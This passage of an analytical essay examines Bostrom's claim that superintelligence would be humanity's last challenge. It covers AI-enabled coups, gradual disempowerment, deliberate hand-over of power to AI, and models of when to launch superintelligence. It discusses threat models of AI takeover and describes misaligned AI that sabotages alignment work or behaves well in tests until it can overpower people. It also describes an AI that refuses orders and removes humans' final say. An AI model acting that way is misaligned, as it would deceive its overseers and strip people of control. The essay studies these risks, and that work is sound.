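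A guaranteed 20 percent share and a 20 percent chance of everything bring the same amount on average, so preferring the guarantee depends on each extra share being worth less than the one before. Suppose that a share *x* is worth √*x*. The guaranteed 20 percent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning would do better to accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, and its rival, with an 80 percent chance, any share above 64 percent. Any deal that gives the weaker country between 4 and 36 percent therefore leaves both better off.

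A deal becomes harder to reach as the race goes on. If the weaker side's chance of winning falls to 1 percent, the favourite has no reason to offer it a share of more than about 2 percent, and once everyone knows who will win, the winner has no selfish reason to offer anything. The same applies within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no single person should be able to seize the government, but those who come to expect that they could do it may change their minds.

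The calculation assumes that governments value each additional share of the world less than the last. A government that wants to spread its ideology everywhere may value the last tenth of the world as much as the first, in which case a deal offers it little beyond a smaller risk of war. The deal also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and nobody knows how to hold a state with superintelligence to a treaty. AI systems might be able to enforce such promises, but they may not be good enough until the race is over.

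MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the sceptic is often right. Searching for drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences until later, because both will probably arrive late, but they want at least a few people to become experts now. For other problems, they would try to gain time, for instance with a ban on interstellar travel like the one Stone proposes.

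Their arguments count more against the view that only alignment matters than against Bostrom's sentence. A coup or war before superintelligence would be an earlier challenge, so it affects whether superintelligence is the last one mainly by changing what superintelligence is like when it arrives, for instance by determining whom it serves. The result may then fit neither of the two cases.

Mixed outcomes of this sort could determine whether Bostrom's "probably" is right. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that superintelligence comes before any other existential catastrophe. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it serves everyone, a 20 percent chance that it is misaligned and a 30 percent chance of something in between. Suppose also that no existential challenge follows in 60 percent of the cases where it serves everyone and in 90 percent of those where it is misaligned. If *p*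 is the chance that none follows a mixed outcome, the chance that superintelligence is the last challenge is

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × *p*) = 0.432 + 0.27*p*.

With these invented numbers, Bostrom is right to say "probably" only if *p* is above about 25 percent.

### AI that obeys a small group

A superintelligence could do exactly what its owners want and still be a disaster for everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power, and refer readers to a 2025 study of the subject by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that follow any order. An insider at a military supplier could hide instructions in its systems. A company far ahead of its rivals could build its own robot army.

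AI would make a coup much easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only three people because machines do the rest, the chance is 97 percent.

A group might also become dominant without breaking any law. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. When growth keeps accelerating, even a small head start becomes more and more valuable. In an example that MacAskill and Moorhouse give, an economy's output at time *t* is *e* to the power of *t*², where *e* is about 2.718. A rival one unit of time ahead on the same path is larger by a factor of

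*e*^(2*t* + 1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. Real growth need not follow this curve, and a government could tax or break up a company that was pulling away. But it would have to act while it was still the stronger of the two.

People can correct this outcome fairly easily at first and hardly at all later. Until machines replace them, soldiers can refuse orders and workers can strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and give many people access to the best systems. They also suggest that AI systems could refuse to help anyone grab power. That would require developers to decide in advance what a system should do if, say, a president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. A system that refuses too readily is hard to correct if its judgement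 is bad, whereas one that never refuses will serve whoever takes control of it.

A coup would also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI to do the fighting, and they couldn't ask many other people to check whether it was trustworthy.

Whether another existential challenge follows depends on how much the group controls and for how long. If it rules only one country, the dangers from other countries remain and may grow, because a rival that expects to fall behind permanently has a reason to attack while it still can. If it rules the whole world permanently, the coup is an existential catastrophe and roughly fits the failure half of Bostrom's sentence. But if the regime falls after a century, or its members use their machines against one another, humanity will face existential challenges again. This outcome therefore supports Bostrom only to the extent that regimes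 can make themselves permanent.

### Safe systems that are dangerous together

Suppose that many people and companies have their own superintelligence and that every system faithfully serves its owner. The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects this to go badly. He sees about a 50 percent chance that interactions between AI systems will cause human extinction, with the danger coming some years after individually safe systems are in operation.

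Pollution is a familiar example of harm that nobody intends. Suppose 100 companies can each build a factory that is worth 10 to the company but does 100 in damage, shared equally among all the companies. Each company gains 10 from its own factory and loses only 1 from the damage it does, so it builds. Once they have all built, each has gained 10 and lost 100, which leaves it 90 worse off than if none had built, even though every AI adviser that recommended building gave its company good selfish advice.

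With powerful enough technology, such damage could threaten everyone's survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of fusion power, which emits no carbon dioxide but still releases heat. No single plant would make a noticeable difference, but suppose fusion plants together added half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Because the Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, that temperature would be multiplied by the fourth root of 1.5, a rise of about 11 percent. From the Earth's average radiating temperature of 255 kelvin, this is a rise of roughly 27 degrees Celsius.

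One reply is that the owners could ask their safe systems to solve this problem. The companies in the example would all prefer a ban on the factories to what happens without one, and their advisers could tell them so. AI could also help negotiate the ban and check that everyone complied. This reply seems strong when the danger is obvious and harms everyone. For instance, by the time fusion plants had made summers unbearable, few owners would still object to a limit.

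But a company gains even more if it alone escapes the ban, so somebody has to enforce it. There may also be many possible agreements and no obviously fair way to choose between them. Safe systems might not be good at this sort of bargaining, because it raises philosophical questions that people haven't answered. An arms race may also leave no time to bargain. A country that makes its weapons wait for a human decision could lose to one that doesn't, even if both would have preferred to keep humans in charge.

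Critch's figure is a personal judgement, and it looks high to anyone who expects well-advised people to usually notice a shared danger and act on it. But even a much smaller probability would count against Bostrom. If everyone dies because many aligned superintelligences failed to cooperate, humanity got past alignment and then met another existential challenge. Counting both as a single challenge called "superintelligence" would make the claim that it is the last much easier to defend, but also much less informative.

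Critch admits he has no success story. His best guess is that the world needs rules or social norms that govern all large-scale computation and leave people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilisation. Until such rules exist, people can still correct their course unless a war or the poisoning of the planet kills everyone.

### Losing influence little by little

Humans could also lose control without a coup or a disaster. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account, in which humans lose influence over the economy as AI replaces their labour and takes over economic decisions. AI produces a growing part of culture and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. AI also runs states as effective bureaucracies in which citizens have little say. Changes in one area speed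 up changes in the others. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, argued in an interview with Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI does exactly what it is told.

The argument rests on the claim that governments serve people because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and that companies serve people because they need workers and customers. Once machines can do all the work, both have much less reason to care what people want. An AI aligned with a ministry will do what is good for the ministry, which may not be good for the public or even for the minister.

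Davidson, who had also worked on the study of coups, made the main criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, not with all humans losing it. People would stop earning wages, but if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the people who own capital. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Human customers would still decide which films and AI companions the machines produce, and people who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, so others would avoid copying them.

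Davidson also finds it hard to imagine how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if they had truthful superintelligent advisers. The advisers would warn them in time, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that solving alignment but having everyone lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

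Kulveit replied that people can own something on paper without controlling it. British tax collectors still work for "His Majesty", but the King has no say in what happens to the money. He also argued that customers' wishes come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture will shape those wishes.

The example of the King is less reassuring for Kulveit's case than it seems, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. If AI took power from today's leaders in a similar way, there would be plenty of warning and resistance.

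Much of the dispute is about how much power a group would lose by keeping humans in charge, and whether it would lose that power once or continually. For example, suppose two groups start with equal power, but one lets its AI systems do whatever makes it more powerful, while the other insists that humans stay in control. If the cautious group loses 10 percent of its power at the start and nothing afterwards, it will permanently keep about 47 percent of the two groups' combined power. If its power instead grows 1 percent less than the other group's each week, its share will drop to about half a percent within ten years.

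Critics of the argument expect something close to a one-time loss, because an aligned AI can seek power for its owners as ruthlessly as any other AI and still let them decide how to use it. Keeping people fed would also be cheap. One commenter estimated that food for everyone now costs about 1 percent of world output. Defenders answer that while a human spends the hours or days needed to understand one decision, a rival's machines will make thousands more. Both sides may be right about different decisions. Owners can let AI run a factory and still own it, but a commander who has to approve every shot could lose the battle.

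*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version that Davidson finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but is slightly misaligned. Users get ahead by giving it more freedom, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI systems deserve their own resources. They prefer systems that play down the danger, and the minority who want the truth keep falling behind. But Davidson thinks such half-aligned AI might not last, because people would have millions of fast systems working on alignment. Those systems would either improve alignment or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the risk of a sudden takeover.

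Jedlička objects that these scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off movements, bans and conflicts before it arrives, a rupture that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable. But people have often resisted successfully because others needed their work, and advanced AI would remove that need. Opposition is therefore likely to achieve more early on. A violent conflict over AI could also be dangerous in itself.

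People would have a long time to correct gradual disempowerment, and Davidson thinks this is a reason to postpone most work on it until the problem is easier to understand. But their power to correct it would shrink as the evidence grew. Rendall treated the danger from superintelligence as mostly a transition risk, which people face once. If Kulveit is right, it is also a background risk, which accumulates for as long as people live alongside machines that don't depend on them. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of losing the last of their influence, they would have a 63 percent chance of losing it within a century. Superintelligence might then be humanity's last challenge only because people never finish dealing with it, and a war or an engineered pandemic could still create a separate existential challenge in the meantime.

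### Handing over on purpose

Some people would welcome a transfer of power to aligned AI. Davidson criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for assuming that handing over decisions is bad. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake *not* to let aligned AI take over from them. He compares leaving humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

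In November 2026, the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that some Anthropic employees think people will eventually hand over decision-making power and in many cases should. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society and OpenAI's Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

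Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

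Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, partly to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems on its own.

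The distinction is clear at the extremes, but many tasks lie between them. An AI that drafts a law, estimates its effects and answers legislators' questions about it has performed three tasks, and the legislators may have little left to do except vote. Building the next AI is also a task, and it affects who will be able to govern later. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Amodei has suggested a limit on AI that develops more powerful AI, which indicates that he sees this difficulty. A society that rejects any transfer of power in principle could therefore still complete such a transfer one task at a time.

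Whether a deliberate hand-over would be wise depends partly on how sure people are that the AI is aligned. Suppose the chance of a good future is 80 percent if humans stay in charge, 99 percent if an aligned AI is in charge, and zero if a misaligned one is. Handing over then improves the odds only if the AI has more than about an 81 percent chance of being aligned. If more testing would raise that chance, waiting is better unless the dangers in the meantime are very high. This calculation leaves out Amodei's point about self-determination, since many people would prefer to make their own decisions even if an AI would make fewer mistakes.

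People could correct a bad hand-over if they kept a real power to take decisions back. A parliament could, for example, give AI an authority for five years and require a new vote to renew it. But a right that has gone unused for 50 years may be of little use if nobody alive knows how to run a power grid or a central bank. As long as people can still take decisions back, deciding whether to do so remains a challenge for humans, possibly an existential one. If they give up that power for good, the AI deals with whatever comes next. Bostrom's sentence would then be true because humans chose to make it true, although an aligned AI with full authority might decide that humans should have some of that authority back.

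### Faithful service to unreliable people

If humans keep the final say, their own errors remain dangerous. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, points out that an aligned AI may faithfully serve people whose values and judgement are unreliable. People developed their moral instincts in a world where they could do only limited good or harm. A superintelligence would give them choices that no human has faced, such as how to treat billions of digital minds, and those instincts may not help.

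Factual mistakes are the easier kind to fix. In early modern Europe, beliefs about witches led to tens of thousands of executions. A merely obedient AI would have helped find the suspects, whereas an honest one would have said that there were no witches. Some evidence suggests that honest AI can change minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But they also worry that people who know how persuasive AI can be will stubbornly ignore it even when it is right. Political leaders may not want honest AI at all, since they already choose many of their advisers for loyalty.

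Mistakes about values are harder to deal with, because people often want things that conflict. Someone may want to keep their religion and also to know whether it is true. An AI that stresses the comfort of belief will conclude that the person wants to be left alone, while one that stresses honesty will conclude that they want to hear the arguments. Both can claim to have done what the person wanted. An AI that only follows preferences adds no wisdom of its own, so it could make it easier for foolish people to ruin themselves.

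Developers could train AI to give more weight to wishes people would still endorse after careful thought. This would probably prevent many disasters, but it would also let the developers' views on what counts as careful thought influence everyone else's decisions. If those views were wrong, users might never notice, because the AI would have helped form the opinions they used to judge it. Wei Dai expects there to be too many philosophical problems like this to solve each one in advance, so he would rather make sure that AI is good at philosophy.

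An aligned superintelligence that only advises people cannot protect them if they ignore its advice. It might repeatedly warn its owners that an experiment could destroy the world, then help them carry it out when ordered to. Another aligned superintelligence might refuse and stop anyone else from trying. This would protect humanity from the experiment, but humans would no longer have the final say.

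## Whether the claim is a reason to build superintelligence sooner or later

Bostrom's sentence implies that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers to humanity, which is a reason to hurry, because people are exposed to those dangers every year they go without one. It also implies that a misaligned one would allow no second attempt, which is a reason to wait until people can get the first one right. Which reason is stronger depends on a few quantities that people can at least guess, and on whose survival counts.

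### Danger that accumulates and danger that comes once

Waiting to build superintelligence adds to background risk, such as the danger of nuclear war, which is about twice as high over twenty years as over ten. Waiting can also reduce the risk from the transition to superintelligence, but only if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom's 2014 book calls the first kind of risk "state risk" and the second "step risk".

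People who live below an unstable slope face a background risk every night they stay. If they can leave only by crossing a flooded river, the crossing is a transition risk. They should probably wait for the water to fall, but not so long that the slope collapses first. The right moment depends on how unstable the slope is, how deep the river is and how fast the water is falling.

### Which technology should come first

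Bostrom argued in 2014 that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. He wrote that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, and he expected it to reduce the danger from later inventions. In a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he said that if advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and then AI, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, he thinks it will handle the other two.

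Suppose that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 5 percent risk of extinction and AI carries a 10 percent risk. If AI comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 81 percent. If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the chance is 90 percent. But putting AI first may leave less time to make it safe, as Bostrom acknowledged in the interview. In this example, AI should still come first if the hurry raises its risk to no more than about 19 percent. If an aligned AI only halved the two later risks, that limit would be about 15 percent.

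None of this requires building AI faster, because slowing down dangerous biology would also help AI arrive first. Bostrom calls the general approach differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2014 he did not want superintelligence to come quickly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of his book, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would let people build machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding of it. He judged the background risk to be low compared with the risk of the transition to superintelligence.

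### How long to wait

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of when to launch superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites it as earlier work. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the background risk and the transition risk. Let *h* be the background risk per year, *p* the transition risk of launching today, and *g* the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks *p*.

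Waiting a year lowers the transition risk by about *g* × *p*. It also brings a chance *h* that some other catastrophe strikes first, which makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well, and the probability of that is 1 − *p*. So waiting pays as long as

*g* × *p* > *h* × (1 − *p*),

which is the same as

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Once the transition risk has fallen to this threshold, people should launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀, above the threshold, it takes

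(1/*g*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*g* + *h*) / *h*]

years to get there, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the background risk is 0.2 percent a year, the transition risk starts at 20 percent, and safety work shrinks the transition risk by 5 percent a year. The best time to launch is when the transition risk reaches the threshold of 0.002/0.052, or about 3.8 percent, which takes about 33 years. Launching then gives humanity a 90 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, compared with 80 percent if it launches today. The exact date matters little, since waiting 20 or 50 years gives 89 percent. But after a century of waiting, the chance falls to 82 percent, and it keeps falling with further delay.

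This assumes that an aligned superintelligence removes the background risk completely. If it leaves a yearly risk of *k*, and people want humanity's expected survival time to be as long as possible, the threshold becomes

(*h* − *k*) / (*g* + *h*).

If superintelligence only halved the background risk, the threshold would be 1.9 percent and the best wait about 47 years. The belief that superintelligence would be the last challenge is therefore a reason to build it sooner, but in this example it shortens the best wait by only 14 years, to 33.

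The rate of safety progress matters at least as much. If the risk shrank by only half a percent a year, launching immediately would be best, because waiting would achieve little. If it shrank by half every year or so, people could finish most of the safety work in less than a decade. The best launch date is furthest away when progress is slow but steady. Nobody has measured this rate, and the risk could even grow for a time if competition makes developers more careless.

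The decision-maker may also care about something narrower than humanity's survival. A government using the same reasoning would launch at a risk of about 17 percent if it saw a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could do harm by making the risk low enough for a selfish government to accept but still much too high for humanity. In the model, though, such a government would launch a few years later even without the technique, once the risk had fallen to 17 percent. The technique makes things worse only if somebody could have used those years to stop the government or change its mind.

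### How dangerous waiting is

The best-known estimates of background risk are still those in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. With some other dangers, this came to his total of one in six. If the total is right, the risk from everything except AI is about 7 percent per century, or 0.08 percent a year. With safety progress of 5 percent a year and a starting risk of 10 percent, the best wait would be about 38 years. (Ord's figure for AI already allows for the efforts people will make to reduce the danger, so launching today would presumably be riskier than that.)

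These numbers were personal judgements, and critics think many of them are far too high. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that neither engineered pandemics nor unaligned AI is nearly as dangerous as Ord believes. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* disputes even his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics by 2100. It argues that the chance of a given event ending humanity is usually that low or far lower, so Ord needs to give a solid argument for his figure. If his estimate of the background risk is ten times too high but his estimate for AI is right, the best wait more than doubles, to about 84 years. If both estimates are ten times too high, the best wait is still about 37 years. The timing depends mainly on how the two risks compare, so general scepticism about existential risk makes the decision less important but not much easier.

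*Superintelligence 27* reports an argument from astronomy, from a conversation with Kenzi Amodei, that the background risk may be higher than Bostrom thought in 2014. People can detect roughly 10^22 stars but have never seen a sign of another civilisation. Some step between the birth of a star and the settlement of space must therefore be extremely hard. If this step, called the Great Filter, lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. It probably isn't a superintelligence that takes over and spreads through space, because we would be able to see that too, so it may be something that comes before AI.

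Participants in the reading group pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. One also thought that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the hard step, perhaps the origin of life, is behind us. The absence of signs of alien civilisations is therefore only weak evidence for building superintelligence sooner.

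### Plagues that could come first

The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos gives a more concrete reason to fear the wait. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he points out that even a brilliant and malicious mind can do nothing without a way to act on the world. The danger comes from what it can control, such as nuclear weapons or biological laboratories, and people already control those. Stalin, for example, was dangerous because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, though he wasn't superintelligent.

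Sotos calls a program that far outperforms people in only one or a few fields a "savant". A superintelligence has to be excellent at everything, so software that is superhuman at biology should exist no later than superintelligence does, and probably earlier. Malicious people could use it to design a plague that ends civilisation. If *N* people each have a small chance *P* per year of doing this, the time by which there is a 50 percent chance that one of them has done it is about

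0.69 / (*N* × *P*) years.

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance, this is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these biologists would shorten the 231 years by 28 days. Even a very dangerous one can't add much to the total risk if people are almost certain to destroy civilisation anyway, since that risk can't exceed 100 percent.

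He concludes that concern about superintelligence is secondary at best, but that doesn't follow for most values of *N*. By his own formula, adding a superintelligence with the 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation that he considers to a world with 3,000 dangerous biologists would cut the 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is likely to come sooner than murderous software, but adding the superintelligence to that world would still halve the expected time. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, although he thinks it is probably too low. He counts a lasting collapse of technology as well as extinction.

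Sotos has a better case that superintelligence might come too late to matter. If it is 20 years away, the chance that a plague ends civilisation first is about 6 percent with 3,000 dangerous people and 45 percent with 30,000. The second case implies a background risk of 3 percent a year, which raises the threshold in Binder's model to 37.5 percent, so a superintelligence with a 20 percent transition risk would be worth launching at once if it could stop the plagues. Sotos rejects this conclusion. He calls building a benevolent superintelligence for protection the "pinnacle of hubris" and would rather limit access to the dangerous tools. His alternative has the advantage of making the wait safer whether or not superintelligence arrives. It also suggests that a pause in AI should start before savant software for biology is widely available, since a later pause would prolong the most dangerous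 period.

### Counting only people now alive

All these calculations concern humanity's survival. Bostrom's 2026 paper instead takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist. He writes that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

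His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

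(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years with superintelligence instead of 40 without it, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. Binder's formula can account for waiting if *h* becomes the yearly risk of death from any cause, since a person who dies of cancer while waiting misses the benefits just as a person who dies in a nuclear war does. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a risk of 2.5 percent a year. With the same 5 percent rate of safety progress, the threshold is 0.025/0.075, or about 33 percent. Bostrom's version, which accounts for people who die after the launch,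 gives 32 percent.

A 20 percent risk of extinction favours launching immediately if the aim is the survival of existing people, but waiting 33 years if the aim is the survival of humanity. At a starting risk of 50 percent, existing people would do best to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 32 percent, while humanity would do best to wait about 51 years, until it has fallen to 3.8 percent. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch because they disagree about whose survival counts.

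The case for launching early on behalf of existing people depends hardly at all on the claim that superintelligence would be the last challenge. Suppose superintelligence cured ageing but left a 0.2 percent yearly risk that some other catastrophe would kill everyone. Life expectancy after a successful launch would still be about 370 years, and the threshold would drop only to about 30 percent.

### What the later models add

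People may care less about years in the distant future. If each year counts 3 percent less than the year before, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to about 44 percent. Life after a successful launch might also be better than life today, which would raise the acceptable risk. The table gives the highest risk at which launching immediately is the best choice under Bostrom's formulas, if safety work shrinks the risk by 5 percent a year. The first row gives Binder's threshold for humanity for comparison.

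| What counts | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.2 percent a year | 3.8 percent |
| Years of life for people now alive | 32 percent |
| The same, with each later year discounted by 3 percent | 23 percent |
| Discounted, with life after the launch twice as good | 38 percent |
| Discounted, with life after the launch infinitely good | 52 percent |

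Even an infinitely good future doesn't justify launching at any risk, because people who wait a little have a better chance of reaching it.

Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Accounting for this makes the waits in his model somewhat longer. The economist Charles Jones had found a similar effect in 2024, in a model of a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. Suppose a person's present life is worth 6 units. If a tenfold income adds 2.3 units, it is worth taking a one-off extinction risk of up to 28 percent to get it. If wealth can never add more than 1 unit,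 the limit is 14 percent however rich people become. When Jones let the AI reduce mortality as well, the planner could tolerate much more risk, because longer life loses value more slowly than extra consumption.

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use its abilities in safety work. If this work removed 70 percent of the risk in the first year and then slowed to 5 percent a year, a 20 percent risk would fall to 6 percent by the end of the first year. That would be the best time to launch for existing people, while the best time for humanity's survival would be about nine years later. This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have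 such a system and then pause, usually for months or a few years.

The advice depends on having time to pause at the end. If several companies reach that stage within months of each other, they may all be afraid to stop, and those that hurried because they expected to pause later will have given up safety work for nothing. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are now only a few months apart.

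In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Developers test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to the risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20 percent, and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. Developers should therefore choose a rule for deciding when to deploy based on test results, instead of fixing a date in advance. But this model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A dangerous system that behaves well until it can overpower people would pass every test, and each pass would make its developers more confident.

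Better medicine could greatly reduce the number of deaths while waiting for superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could expect about as many deaths during a 50-year wait as they would now expect during a ten-year wait. Many critics of the paper think Bostrom should have given such medicine more weight, since it might be developed without superintelligence. He agrees that it would make a longer wait best, but points out that progress has been slow.

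People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. With a constant yearly risk of death, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch risk of up to about 66 percent, and someone who expects sixty more years only about 24 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Those with grandchildren may still prefer a later launch, although he replies that the young have parents and grandparents they would like to save.

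### Objections to the paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI more than almost anyone else has, and that he finds the conclusion of Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the analysis they postpone might come too late.

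Bostrom replied to similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be one part of a more plausible view, and the parts are worth studying one at a time. He had already studied the opposite perspective in earlier papers, which concentrate on future generations. He had meant to cover it here too, but left it for later work that he admitted might never appear. The paper also warns that its models don't support any particular policy on their own. These points are a fair defence of the research, but people can easily quote the comparison with surgery and the advice about harbours without the warning.

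Häggström also doubts that the models describe what existing people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Jan Kulveit argued in the online discussion that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world to continue, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about distant generations. One critic replied that governments also plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

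Both can be right, because caring even a little about the future changes the result. Another critic considered what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, they could wait 22 years instead of nine, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 32 to 17 percent.

The same critic objected to a footnote that lets readers interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild.

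Bostrom responded that the simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and isn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that the second deal also produces very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but his models don't include them. If they matter, they may also count against a launch that risks everyone's life.

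Häggström's most practical objection concerns consent. A surgeon normally asks the patient first, while launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody currently has a way to obtain that, and a majority who expect to benefit could still impose the risk on the rest. But the surgery comparison is much less persuasive without some form of consent.

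### A ban, and the danger of never building it

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help the world through the transition.

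Given their estimates of the danger, a long ban makes sense even in the models others use to argue for speed. Suppose launching today would be fatal with 99 percent probability, and safety work shrinks this risk by 1 percent a year. With a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, humanity should wait about 178 years, which would raise its chance of survival from 1 percent to about 58 percent. Even people who cared only about those now alive should wait about 36 years. The dispute over a ban is therefore mostly about how likely a launch is to be fatal and how quickly safety work can reduce that risk.

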